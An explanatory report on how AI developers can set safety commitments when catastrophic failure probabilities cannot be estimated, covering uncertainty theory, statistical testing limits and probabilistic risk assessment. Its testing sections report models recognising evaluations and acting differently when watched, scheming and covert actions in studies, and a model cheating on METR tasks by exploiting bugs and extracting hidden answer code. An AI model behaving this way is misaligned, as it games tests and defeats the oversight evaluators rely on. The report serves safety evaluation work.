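# Rule-based safety commitments for AI deployment when failure probabilities cannot be estimated

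## What does it mean that a failure probability cannot be estimated?

A safety commitment in artificial intelligence (AI) is a published undertaking by a developer or regulator about what must be true before anyone trains an AI system, uses it internally or releases it. Older safety fields often tie such commitments to a failure probability. In aviation, for example, engineers estimate how often a part will fail, and a regulator compares the estimate with a limit. For the gravest harms that an advanced AI system might cause, such as decisive help to someone building a biological weapon, no estimate is generally accepted, but developers still have to decide what to do with their systems. People often say that the probability of failure "cannot be estimated" in these cases, but the phrase covers several situations, some of which a larger test budget would resolve.

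### A release decision

A developer with a finished model has three *options*. It can release the model fully, to anyone who wants it; release it in stages, first to a few vetted organisations and then more widely if nothing goes wrong; or withhold it. A *state of the world* is a complete description of the facts that bear on the decision and that the developer does not control. Suppose the only such fact that matters is whether the model's safeguards stop people who try to misuse it. An *outcome* is what follows from one option in one state.

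| Option | The safeguards hold | The safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone has the benefits at once | Grave and widespread harm |
| Staged release | The benefits arrive late | Harm through a few users, and perhaps time to stop |
| Withholding | No benefits | No benefits and no harm |

The failure probability is the probability of the right-hand column.

The developer can use *case-by-case judgement*, weighing everything it knows about the model when the model is ready. It can instead follow a *rule*, an instruction fixed in advance that settles what to do when a stated condition holds, without a fresh weighing. For example, a rule might require the developer to withhold a model if a test finds that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Or the developer can adopt a *default*, a course it takes unless a stated kind of evidence or authority overrides it, such as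 releasing in stages unless an outside evaluator has approved full release.

### From known frequencies to unlisted outcomes

Some failures happen at a known rate. Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) gives the example of champagne bottles. A producer cannot tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them do, so the producer can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like labour or materials. An AI developer with millions of logged requests can estimate in much the same way how often small faults occur, such as its model wrongly refusing a harmless question.

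The developer may not know that refusal rate on the day of release. But the rate exists, and the developer can estimate it from more logs, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The obstacle here is time and money, although a sufficiently rare failure can require more testing than anyone could carry out.

Other gaps do not close with more data of the same kind. Econometricians call them identification problems, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the basic arithmetic. To use invented figures, suppose a developer can read the logs of 90 percent of its model's sessions, and the other 10 percent run on customers' private installations. One logged session in a thousand ends in a serious failure, and nobody knows anything about the private sessions. The overall failure rate then lies between 0.09 percent, if the private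 sessions never fail, and 10.09 percent, if they always do. Ten times as many logs would make the one-in-a-thousand estimate more precise, but the range would still be ten percentage points wide because 10 percent of sessions would still be unobserved.

Only a different kind of data or an assumption will narrow that gap. The usual assumption is that the data are "missing at random", which here means that private sessions resemble logged ones. This would bring the estimate back to a single number, one in a thousand, but it is hard to believe here because a customer with something to hide has good reason to prefer the private installation. Dominitz and Manski restate Manski's earlier "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

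Finally, the harm may be of a kind that nobody has listed. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", so the decision maker must list the possible states before assigning anything to them. The table above has columns for only two states, and there are surely more. A state without a column has no probability, and a developer who later adds the column must take probability away from the others, since the total has to stay at one.

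Knight proposed to keep the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and to call the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty". People can measure risk by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from statistics, as with fires in buildings. Other estimates have "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example was a manufacturer considering a large expansion of a factory. The manufacturer forms an opinion, and even judges how far to trust it, but the decision is too unlike others for records of similar cases to show how often such judgements are wrong.

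Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. One can always form a class of similar cases "if the bars are let down", and the dispute about AI is largely about how similar the cases must be. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that experts do have precedents to reason from. He splits extinction through AI into three components: the arrival of AI more capable than people, its misalignment with human interests, and the destruction of a less capable species by a more capable one. For the first he points to games such as chess and Go, for the second to existing systems that did something other than what their makers wanted, and for the third to animals that humans or invasive species wiped out. The estimate is the product of the component probabilities. Tokson grants that these precedents share only some features with extinction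 through AI. The estimate therefore has a basis, but each forecaster chooses it. Someone who picks the general record of new technologies instead of the record of invasive species will get a far lower number, and the data do not settle which class is right.

Policy analysts use a wider term, *deep uncertainty*. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that relates the driving forces to one another, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Any one of these is enough. In the release example, experts may disagree about how a leaked protocol would lead to an epidemic, how likely the safeguards are to fail, or how much a year's delay in medical benefits matters. Dominitz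 and Manski use the term more narrowly, treating "deep uncertainty", "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as synonyms for having a list of possible states but no probabilities for them, which leaves out disagreement about values.

### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a die to separate ignorance from randomness. ("P(doom)" is the popular name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Suppose you have seen three of the six faces, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* in a star, meaning how confident you can be that the next roll will show one, is 1/6 because only one face certainly has a star. Its *plausibility*, meaning how far a star is still possible, is 4/6 because two faces certainly have none. The gap of 3/6 corresponds to the three hidden faces. You could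 close it by collecting statistics on rolls or turning the die over, but not by thinking harder about the visible faces.

The natural single estimate is 1/3, the share of visible faces that have a star. It assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, which is the missing-at-random assumption again. Without that assumption, Dominitz and Manski's formula gives a range of 1/6 to 4/6 for a die with half of its faces unobserved and a star on a third of the rest. Lohn reaches the same two numbers.

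Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet of numbers that add up to one, for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.25 and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.001. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Dividing the first entry by the sum of the first two gives back 0.001 and 0.25. With these triplets, the groups would see equally little evidence for extinction but would differ over the evidence against it and over how much they do not know. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility, but it shows how little we can learn about the grounds for a judgement from a single probability.

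When experts disagree, the method's results can depend heavily on how their views are combined. Lohn takes two experts, one who assigns 15 percent to catastrophe and one who assigns 20 percent, with each assigning the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining them, gives catastrophe a belief and a plausibility of 0.042. Yager's rule, another standard way, counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, and adds that policymakers should be as sceptical of experts' figures for the strength of evidence as of their probabilities. The die example is also simpler than a model release, because everyone knows that a die has six equally likely outcomes, whereas nobody knows how many outcomes a release could have.

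### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians reject the premise that a failure probability cannot be estimated. They take the probability to be a credence, a person's degree of belief, rather than a measurable property of the model. They argue that anyone who has to act can be treated as committed to some credence.

In *Truth and probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) proposed measuring degrees of belief by the odds at which a person will bet, and gave axioms for choice from which the laws of probability follow. Everyday choices can serve as bets. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the way but could walk across a field to ask. The farther he would walk, the less sure he is. Similarly, the number of weeks a developer would hold back a model to get a decisive test of its safeguards measures the developer's doubt about them.

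The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same theory. The standard argument for it is that credences that obey the laws of probability protect a person from bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone whose credences break those laws might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the safeguards hold, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if they fail. She would spend $1.20 and collect only one dollar in either case. The statistician Leonard Savage completed the theory in 1954 by deriving probabilities and values together from preferences. He showed that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms chooses as if she maximised expected value under a single probability function.

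This argument has real force for the release decision. Let *B* be what full release gains over withholding if the safeguards hold, *L* what it loses if they fail, and *p* the probability that they fail. Release has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is 999 times the gain, the threshold is one in a thousand. A developer who releases the model acts as if *p* were below the threshold, and one who withholds it acts as if *p* were above. Staged release doesn't avoid this choice, because it has a threshold too. So "cannot be estimated" can only mean "estimated badly". A bad estimate should be improved, and refusing to state it only shields it from criticism.

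Even Knight admitted that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances of drawing either color were equal.

### Ellsberg's urns and Manski's certitudes

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that do not fit any single credence. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls. Another holds 100 balls, black and white in unknown proportion. You choose an urn and a colour, and you win a prize if you draw a ball of that colour. Many people prefer the known urn whether they bet on black or on white. Preferring it for black implies that black has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it for white implies the same of white. The two probabilities must add up to one, so no single credence fits both choices. Later experiments found the same pattern.

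A Bayesian will answer that these people are making a mistake, and experiments alone cannot prove her wrong, because they show how people act, not how they should act. But much of the objection's appeal came from the claim that one can infer a credence from any action, which is true only for people who obey the axioms. The dispute is about whether a reasonable person must obey them when there is little evidence.

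*Imprecise probability* can represent the beliefs of the people in Ellsberg's experiment without contradiction, because it replaces the single probability with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this set to a committee whose members each hold one precise view. If the committee's figures for black in the unknown urn run from 0.3 to 0.7, and you judge every bet by its least favourable figure, both bets on that urn look worse than an even chance.

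The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, accuses Bayesians of confusing a definite credence that someone has measured crudely with a state of belief that ought not to be definite, given the evidence. Better measurement helps only with the first. A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An analyst who has no idea whether the next attack on a safeguard will succeed may say 50 percent. A colleague who has watched 500 of 1,000 similar attacks succeed will also say 50 percent, but the colleague's figure is far more useful to anyone planning a release. A Bayesian can record the difference elsewhere, in how readily each would revise the figure.

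Someone who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one may turn down a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on one proposition. The first loses $10 if the proposition is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. Together they pay $5 for certain. Yet someone whose credence runs from 10 to 80 percent may turn down both in succession, because each bet is favorable at some probabilities in that range and unfavorable at others. Chandler, one of several philosophers to answer Elga, notes that such models have still spread widely through statistics, engineering, AI and economics. Elga's case is a serious problem for the view that one rational person may hold a range. It has less bearing on a published commitment, where the range can come from many people, each of whom may hold a precise probability.

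Manski's complaint carries more weight in that public setting. He calls a strong belief without a credible foundation *incredible certitude*, and the clash of several such beliefs *dueling certitudes*. Dominitz and Manski extend the criticism to Bayesian treatments of missing data, which require a probability distribution over the possible assumptions, though there is commonly little credible basis for choosing one. The laws of probability do not supply that basis. They require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, as the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* observes of P(doom) figures, and a person can be consistent at 0.001 or at 0.25. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also warns that policy advice built on predictions can, under deep uncertainty, undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

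### A number that others could accept

Much of the Bayesian case can stand. A developer who releases a model may well have a credence that it will fail, and writing that credence down may be useful. But the people the release exposes to harm, and the regulator who has to answer to them, did not choose that credence and can ask why they should accept it. For the champagne bottles, the answer is records that anyone can check, but the developer of an unprecedented model may have only its own confidence to offer.

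A failure probability "cannot be estimated" when there is no number that informed parties could be expected to accept as a basis for the decision. How exact the number must be depends on what is at stake. If everyone accepts that the probability is between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and that the threshold for release is one in a thousand, they can settle the decision without a point estimate. They can't settle it this way if the range they accept extends across the threshold.

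This test applies equally to high and low estimates of risk. Tokson quotes a principle from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Its supporters use it against high estimates of the probability of catastrophe. But reasonable people can reject a low estimate just as easily, and a developer who calls full release safe enough relies on one.

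## Can testing show that a dangerous failure is rare enough?

A developer without records of past failures can test the model before release by running it many times and counting the dangerous failures. Finding none is evidence against a high failure rate, but it does not prove that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in each trial with the same probability *p*, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another. The model gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

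(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent, representative trials without a failure, and the approximation is called the *rule of three*.

A thousand clean trials therefore give a bound of 0.003, or one in 333. A million give a bound of three in a million, but a model that failed at that rate would fail 3,000 times in a billion requests. To lower the bound to one in a hundred million, or ten failures in a billion requests, the developer needs 300 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 470 million trials in total.

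Drug regulators use the same rule. When nobody in a drug's trials suffers a particular side effect, they take 3/*n* as the upper limit on its risk, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. But *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked, because a side effect that nobody noticed is counted as one that didn't occur.

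The same is true of a dangerous answer from an AI model. A thousand copies of a model, each giving one answer a second, would complete 300 million trials in three and a half days, but an expert spending ten minutes on each answer would need 50 million hours to check them. An automated judge would be much faster, but if it missed nine dangerous answers out of ten, the true bound would be ten times higher than the calculated one.

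### What engineers concluded about life-critical software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

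Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the test record of one experimental program and estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target failure rate, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

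They allowed one exception, for software that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This can help with testing AI models, since a developer can run trials much faster than any single customer would. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their own work, that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the method for telling right answers from wrong ones.

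A Bayesian might hope to learn more from a clean run, because she can combine it with what she believed before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much more. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer who starts out treating every possible rate as equally likely, as a stand-in for ignorance. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another *t* hours is

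*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure support a 50% chance of another thousand without failure, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of another million.

An observer with a more favourable starting belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that conclusion comes from the starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who, after seeing a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, gives it a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without failure. They asked what this observer must have believed before the test. In one of their examples, the observer had already put the chance at 46 percent.

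A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence that a dangerous failure will be rare enough in the next one. If ten earlier systems built by the same method all met the target, and an observer knew nothing else about the method, the probability that the next system will meet it is 11/12. No AI developer has even that record for its most serious failures, because nobody has established that ten earlier models met such a target.

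Neither paper says that testing is useless. Littlewood and Strigini explained in 2011 that they had meant the limit on what tests can establish depends on the system and the evidence, and complained that readers had credited them with a fixed number. They also objected to people using their argument to defend certification without numbers, which is how civil aviation certifies software.

### Attackers, new uses and shared faults

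The rule of three also requires that the trials resemble real use, and for the most serious misuse they don't. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one request in a hundred million from ordinary users. An attacker tries variations, keeps the ones that bring him closer and, once something works, can repeat it or share it. The safeguards may then fail on nearly all of his requests while the average failure rate over all users hardly changes. Developers should hire people to attack the model before release, but those attempts are not a random sample of what later attackers will try.

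Honest users can also make requests that differ from those tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has a reliability only in a particular environment, and that the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which minor changes to the form of a request that preserved its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. If the tests leave out some kinds of real request, the developer again faces Dominitz and Manski's identification problem.

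A developer also changes its model after release. Each change may introduce a new fault, and the clean record belongs to the old version.

Aircraft designers hoped to get around the limits of testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output most of them agreed on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli showed that this calculation is worthless without independence. For a system that runs once a second, the chance of failure in an hour could then be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

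Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

Those programs at least had different authors, whereas copies of one AI model share everything they learned in training, so an input that defeats one copy will probably defeat the rest. Running a thousand copies on the same request is therefore closer to one trial than to a thousand. Similarly, a developer that uses a second model to check the first cannot multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail, unless it knows that the models fail independently.

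### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. It may therefore behave differently when tested, unlike a valve, which works the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked questions designed to reveal whether the models could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that a random test transcript would look more like a test to it than a random real one about 89 percent of the time. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest tested model scored higher than its older ones.

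These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Some models also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed awareness of being tested in 20 percent of cases early in its training and 80 percent later. The research group Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. These counts are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

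It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed passages in which a model reasoned that it was in a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the model took covert actions, such as hiding information relevant to its task. The same paper cites a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. The two experiments used different models and measured different behaviour, so both results may well be right. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six openly available models, concludes that no single measure captures evaluation awareness.

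However, a small average effect is not enough to support a bound on rare failures. A model that behaves dangerously on one real request in a million, but never when it recognises a test, could pass 300 million such tests and still fail on real requests a hundred times more often than the bound allows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

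### A result that depends on the scoring

Testers must decide what counts as a failure before they can count failures. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) published a measurement of how capable OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is, and the result depended almost entirely on this decision. A count of safety failures can depend on scoring in the same way.

METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that there are more than 100 tasks, which would take a person from a few minutes to a whole day. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that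 the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually scores cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. Scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

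Each way of scoring can be defended. A model that breaks the rules has not shown that it can do the task honestly, but it has shown an ability that someone worried about dangerous behaviour would want to count. More trials would narrow the intervals but would not settle which score to use. METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

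METR also drew some reassurance from the misbehaviour, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a longer clean record is not always better evidence of safety.

### When a statistical certificate is sound

Levy and Perl argue for testing. They say that governments require developers to show that high-risk AI systems are safe but don't specify what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. They propose a two-stage remedy. In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable failure rate, and ε, the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. For a car's automatic emergency brake, ε might cover glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Choosing δ is a value judgement, and Levy and Perl want the authority to make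 it in public before anyone tests the system.

The second stage uses two statistical methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the inside of the model:

1. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and makes many randomly disturbed copies within ε.
2. For each copy, the tester records how much confidence the system gave to its best wrong answer.
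3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and if necessary tries to transform them so that they do. The fitted curve then gives the probability that a random disturbance will cause an error.
4. The tester repeats this for a random selection of images and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, supplies a margin of error.
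5. If the average plus the margin is no higher than δ, the system passes.

RoMA has some experimental support. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, its estimates were within 1 percent of that answer. In a test of language models on text with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, which removes the formal guarantee. Even so, in one case RoMA's estimate of the share of correct results was 94.44 percent, and the true figure was 94.61 percent.

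An error of 0.17 percentage points matters little if the authority will accept one failure in a hundred. But for their braking example, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, and the error is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. They say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. If δ is one in a billion for each disturbed image and the confidence level is 99 percent, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the sampled average is zero. If δ is one in a hundred, it requires about 23,000. The braking example is a proof of concept and includes no test results from a real system.

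Levy and Perl acknowledge other limits. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε, and it lapses if conditions of use change materially. Random sampling can also miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly. Within those limits, their approach is sound for failures that testers can define in advance and observe often enough to count, and that occur at a stable rate in use. Failures that can meet these conditions include a camera misreading signs in glare and a model refusing harmless questions.

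Whether a failure belongs in this group depends on whether the developer could check its test result against real use, and correct it, before the feared harm happened. The developer could do this for wrongful refusals. If tests put the rate below one in a hundred and the first week's logs show one in twenty, the developer has annoyed some customers and can fix the model. If the failure is decisive help with a biological weapon, the first evidence that the rate was higher than the tests indicated might be an epidemic. Testing for it is still worthwhile, because a single failure can be reason enough to stop a release, but the developer cannot infer from a clean run how the model will respond to someone determined to make it fail.

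## What can probabilistic risk assessment deliver for AI?

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) to estimate the probability of accidents that are too rare to measure directly, such as nuclear meltdowns. They break the accident into smaller events, many of which happen often enough to count, and calculate the probability of the whole from the probabilities of the parts. Several groups are now adapting PRA to AI, hoping to estimate the probability of catastrophes that testing cannot rule out.

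### From a broken pipe to a number

Analysts begin by listing the *hazards*, meaning the sources of possible harm, and the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe. An *event tree* works forwards from one of these events. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, and the analyst gives failure a *conditional probability*, which is its probability given everything that has already happened on that path. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that the containment building leaks one time in 10 when the cooling has failed. Radiation then escapes along this path with a frequency of

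1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = one in a million per year

The figure for the cooling comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose the cooling fails if the power goes out or if both of its pumps break. The power goes out with probability 0.0075, and each pump breaks with probability 0.05. If the pumps break independently, both break with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the cooling fails with probability about 0.01. But if the pumps break only in floods that disable both, then both break with probability 0.05, and the cooling fails with probability nearly 0.06.

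Analysts repeat this for every path they have identified and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in the same harm. They then compare the total with a *risk threshold*, the highest probability of that harm that a regulator or operator will accept.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study the first large-scale use of event and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, although engineers had already used PRA in the Apollo space programme. The study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

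In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's event and fault trees as a real advance but criticized its thin data, some of its statistics, its treatment of failures that share a cause, and a text so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study greatly understated its margins of error. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Lewis's group still wanted the Commission to use the method more widely, for example to decide which safety problems deserved the most attention.

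### Likelihood in bands

AI developers mostly measure what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and what defences they meet.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a version of PRA for AI systems. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators and breakers. Assessors therefore work through a catalogue of the system's *aspects*: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous fields, its *affordances* (what it can access, such as the internet) and the areas of society it could harm. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible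 for the system while the others stay fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. The harm may come from competence, as when a model plans a cyberattack well, or from incompetence, as when its faulty predictions lead people to mismanage a power station.

The assessors then trace each path from the model to the harm and estimate its steps. In a simplified case,

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

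Assessors can use other evidence at any step. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of their attempts, an assessor can cite this as partial evidence of how often an attacker would succeed.

The assessment places likelihood and severity in bands. Likelihood level 8 covers probabilities from certainty down to 1 in 10, level 7 from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on. The six severity levels range from at least one death, or $10 million of damage, to at least 500 million deaths. A fixed table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. An event with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 that would kill at least 3.5 million people has a risk level of 7.

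When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons. If they still differ, the team records the highest estimate that someone can justify. The final report card also uses the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that one alarming scenario isn't hidden in an average. Fifty scenarios at level 5 therefore produce the same level on the report card as a single one, although a separate table counts them.

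Wisakanto and colleagues have built a spreadsheet that takes assessors through the process. The version they described was an early one in its first user tests. They concede that the risk levels will be imprecise and that a second assessment may not reproduce them exactly.

### Nine models of cyberattack

The research organisation SaferAI aims for finer numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected yearly damage from one type of attack as

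attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They first use reports of past attacks to estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they ask how each factor would change if the attackers had a model with a given score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks. The increase in risk is the model's *uplift*.

Few records show how AI changes these factors, so estimates of the changes come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements. SaferAI uses a modified Delphi process, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss their disagreements with a facilitator's help, and then estimate again. Each expert gives a most likely value and an interval for each factor. A *Monte Carlo simulation* then draws one value per factor from distributions fitted to these answers, multiplies the values, and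 repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of attack. In seven, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI available at the time. It was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

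Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the Delphi process, which covered only one of the nine attack types. Their confidence varied widely. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about the effect of AI when it could solve harder benchmark tasks. To widen coverage, SaferAI also had language models play the part of experts. The models gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans did, and their answers were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

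Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could find and correct the weak ones.

### Five uncertain steps

A small example shows how quickly the uncertainty can grow. Suppose a catastrophe in a given year requires five steps: someone sets out to make a biological weapon with a model's help, gets past the model's safeguards, receives good enough help, succeeds in the laboratory, and causes an epidemic. Experts agree that the probability of each step, given the earlier ones, is between 0.1 and 0.5, but they can't agree on a narrower range.

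If every step has a probability of 0.1, the product is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and if every step has a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.031. No expert's range spans more than a factor of five, but the range of the product spans a factor of 3,125. That covers four likelihood levels on the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues. If the epidemic would kill at least 3.5 million people, the risk level could be anything from 6 to 8. Their rule for disagreements would probably set it at 8 as a precaution, not because the probability had been measured.

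A Monte Carlo simulation would give a much narrower range, because it adds an assumption about how the errors in the five estimates are related. Suppose that equal ratios within each step's range are equally likely, so that the value is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.4. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, because an estimate that is too high at one step is often offset by one that is too low at another, but this doesn't happen if all the errors go in the same direction.

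| Assumption about the errors | Range of the product | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 to 0.031 | 3,125 |
| They all move together (90% interval) | 0.000015 to 0.021 | about 1,400 |
| They are unrelated (90% interval) | 0.0001 to 0.003 | about 30 |

Assuming unrelated errors therefore shrinks the uncertainty from a factor of about 3,000 to a factor of about 30 without any new observations. Using conditional probabilities does not justify this assumption. Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the events, such as a skilled attacker being more likely to succeed at several steps. The errors in the estimates can still be related, because the same expert may have estimated all five steps with the same mistaken view of what AI can do.

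Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling the connections between factors takes a lot of work, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. It can also introduce new estimates that are as uncertain as the ones it was meant to improve.

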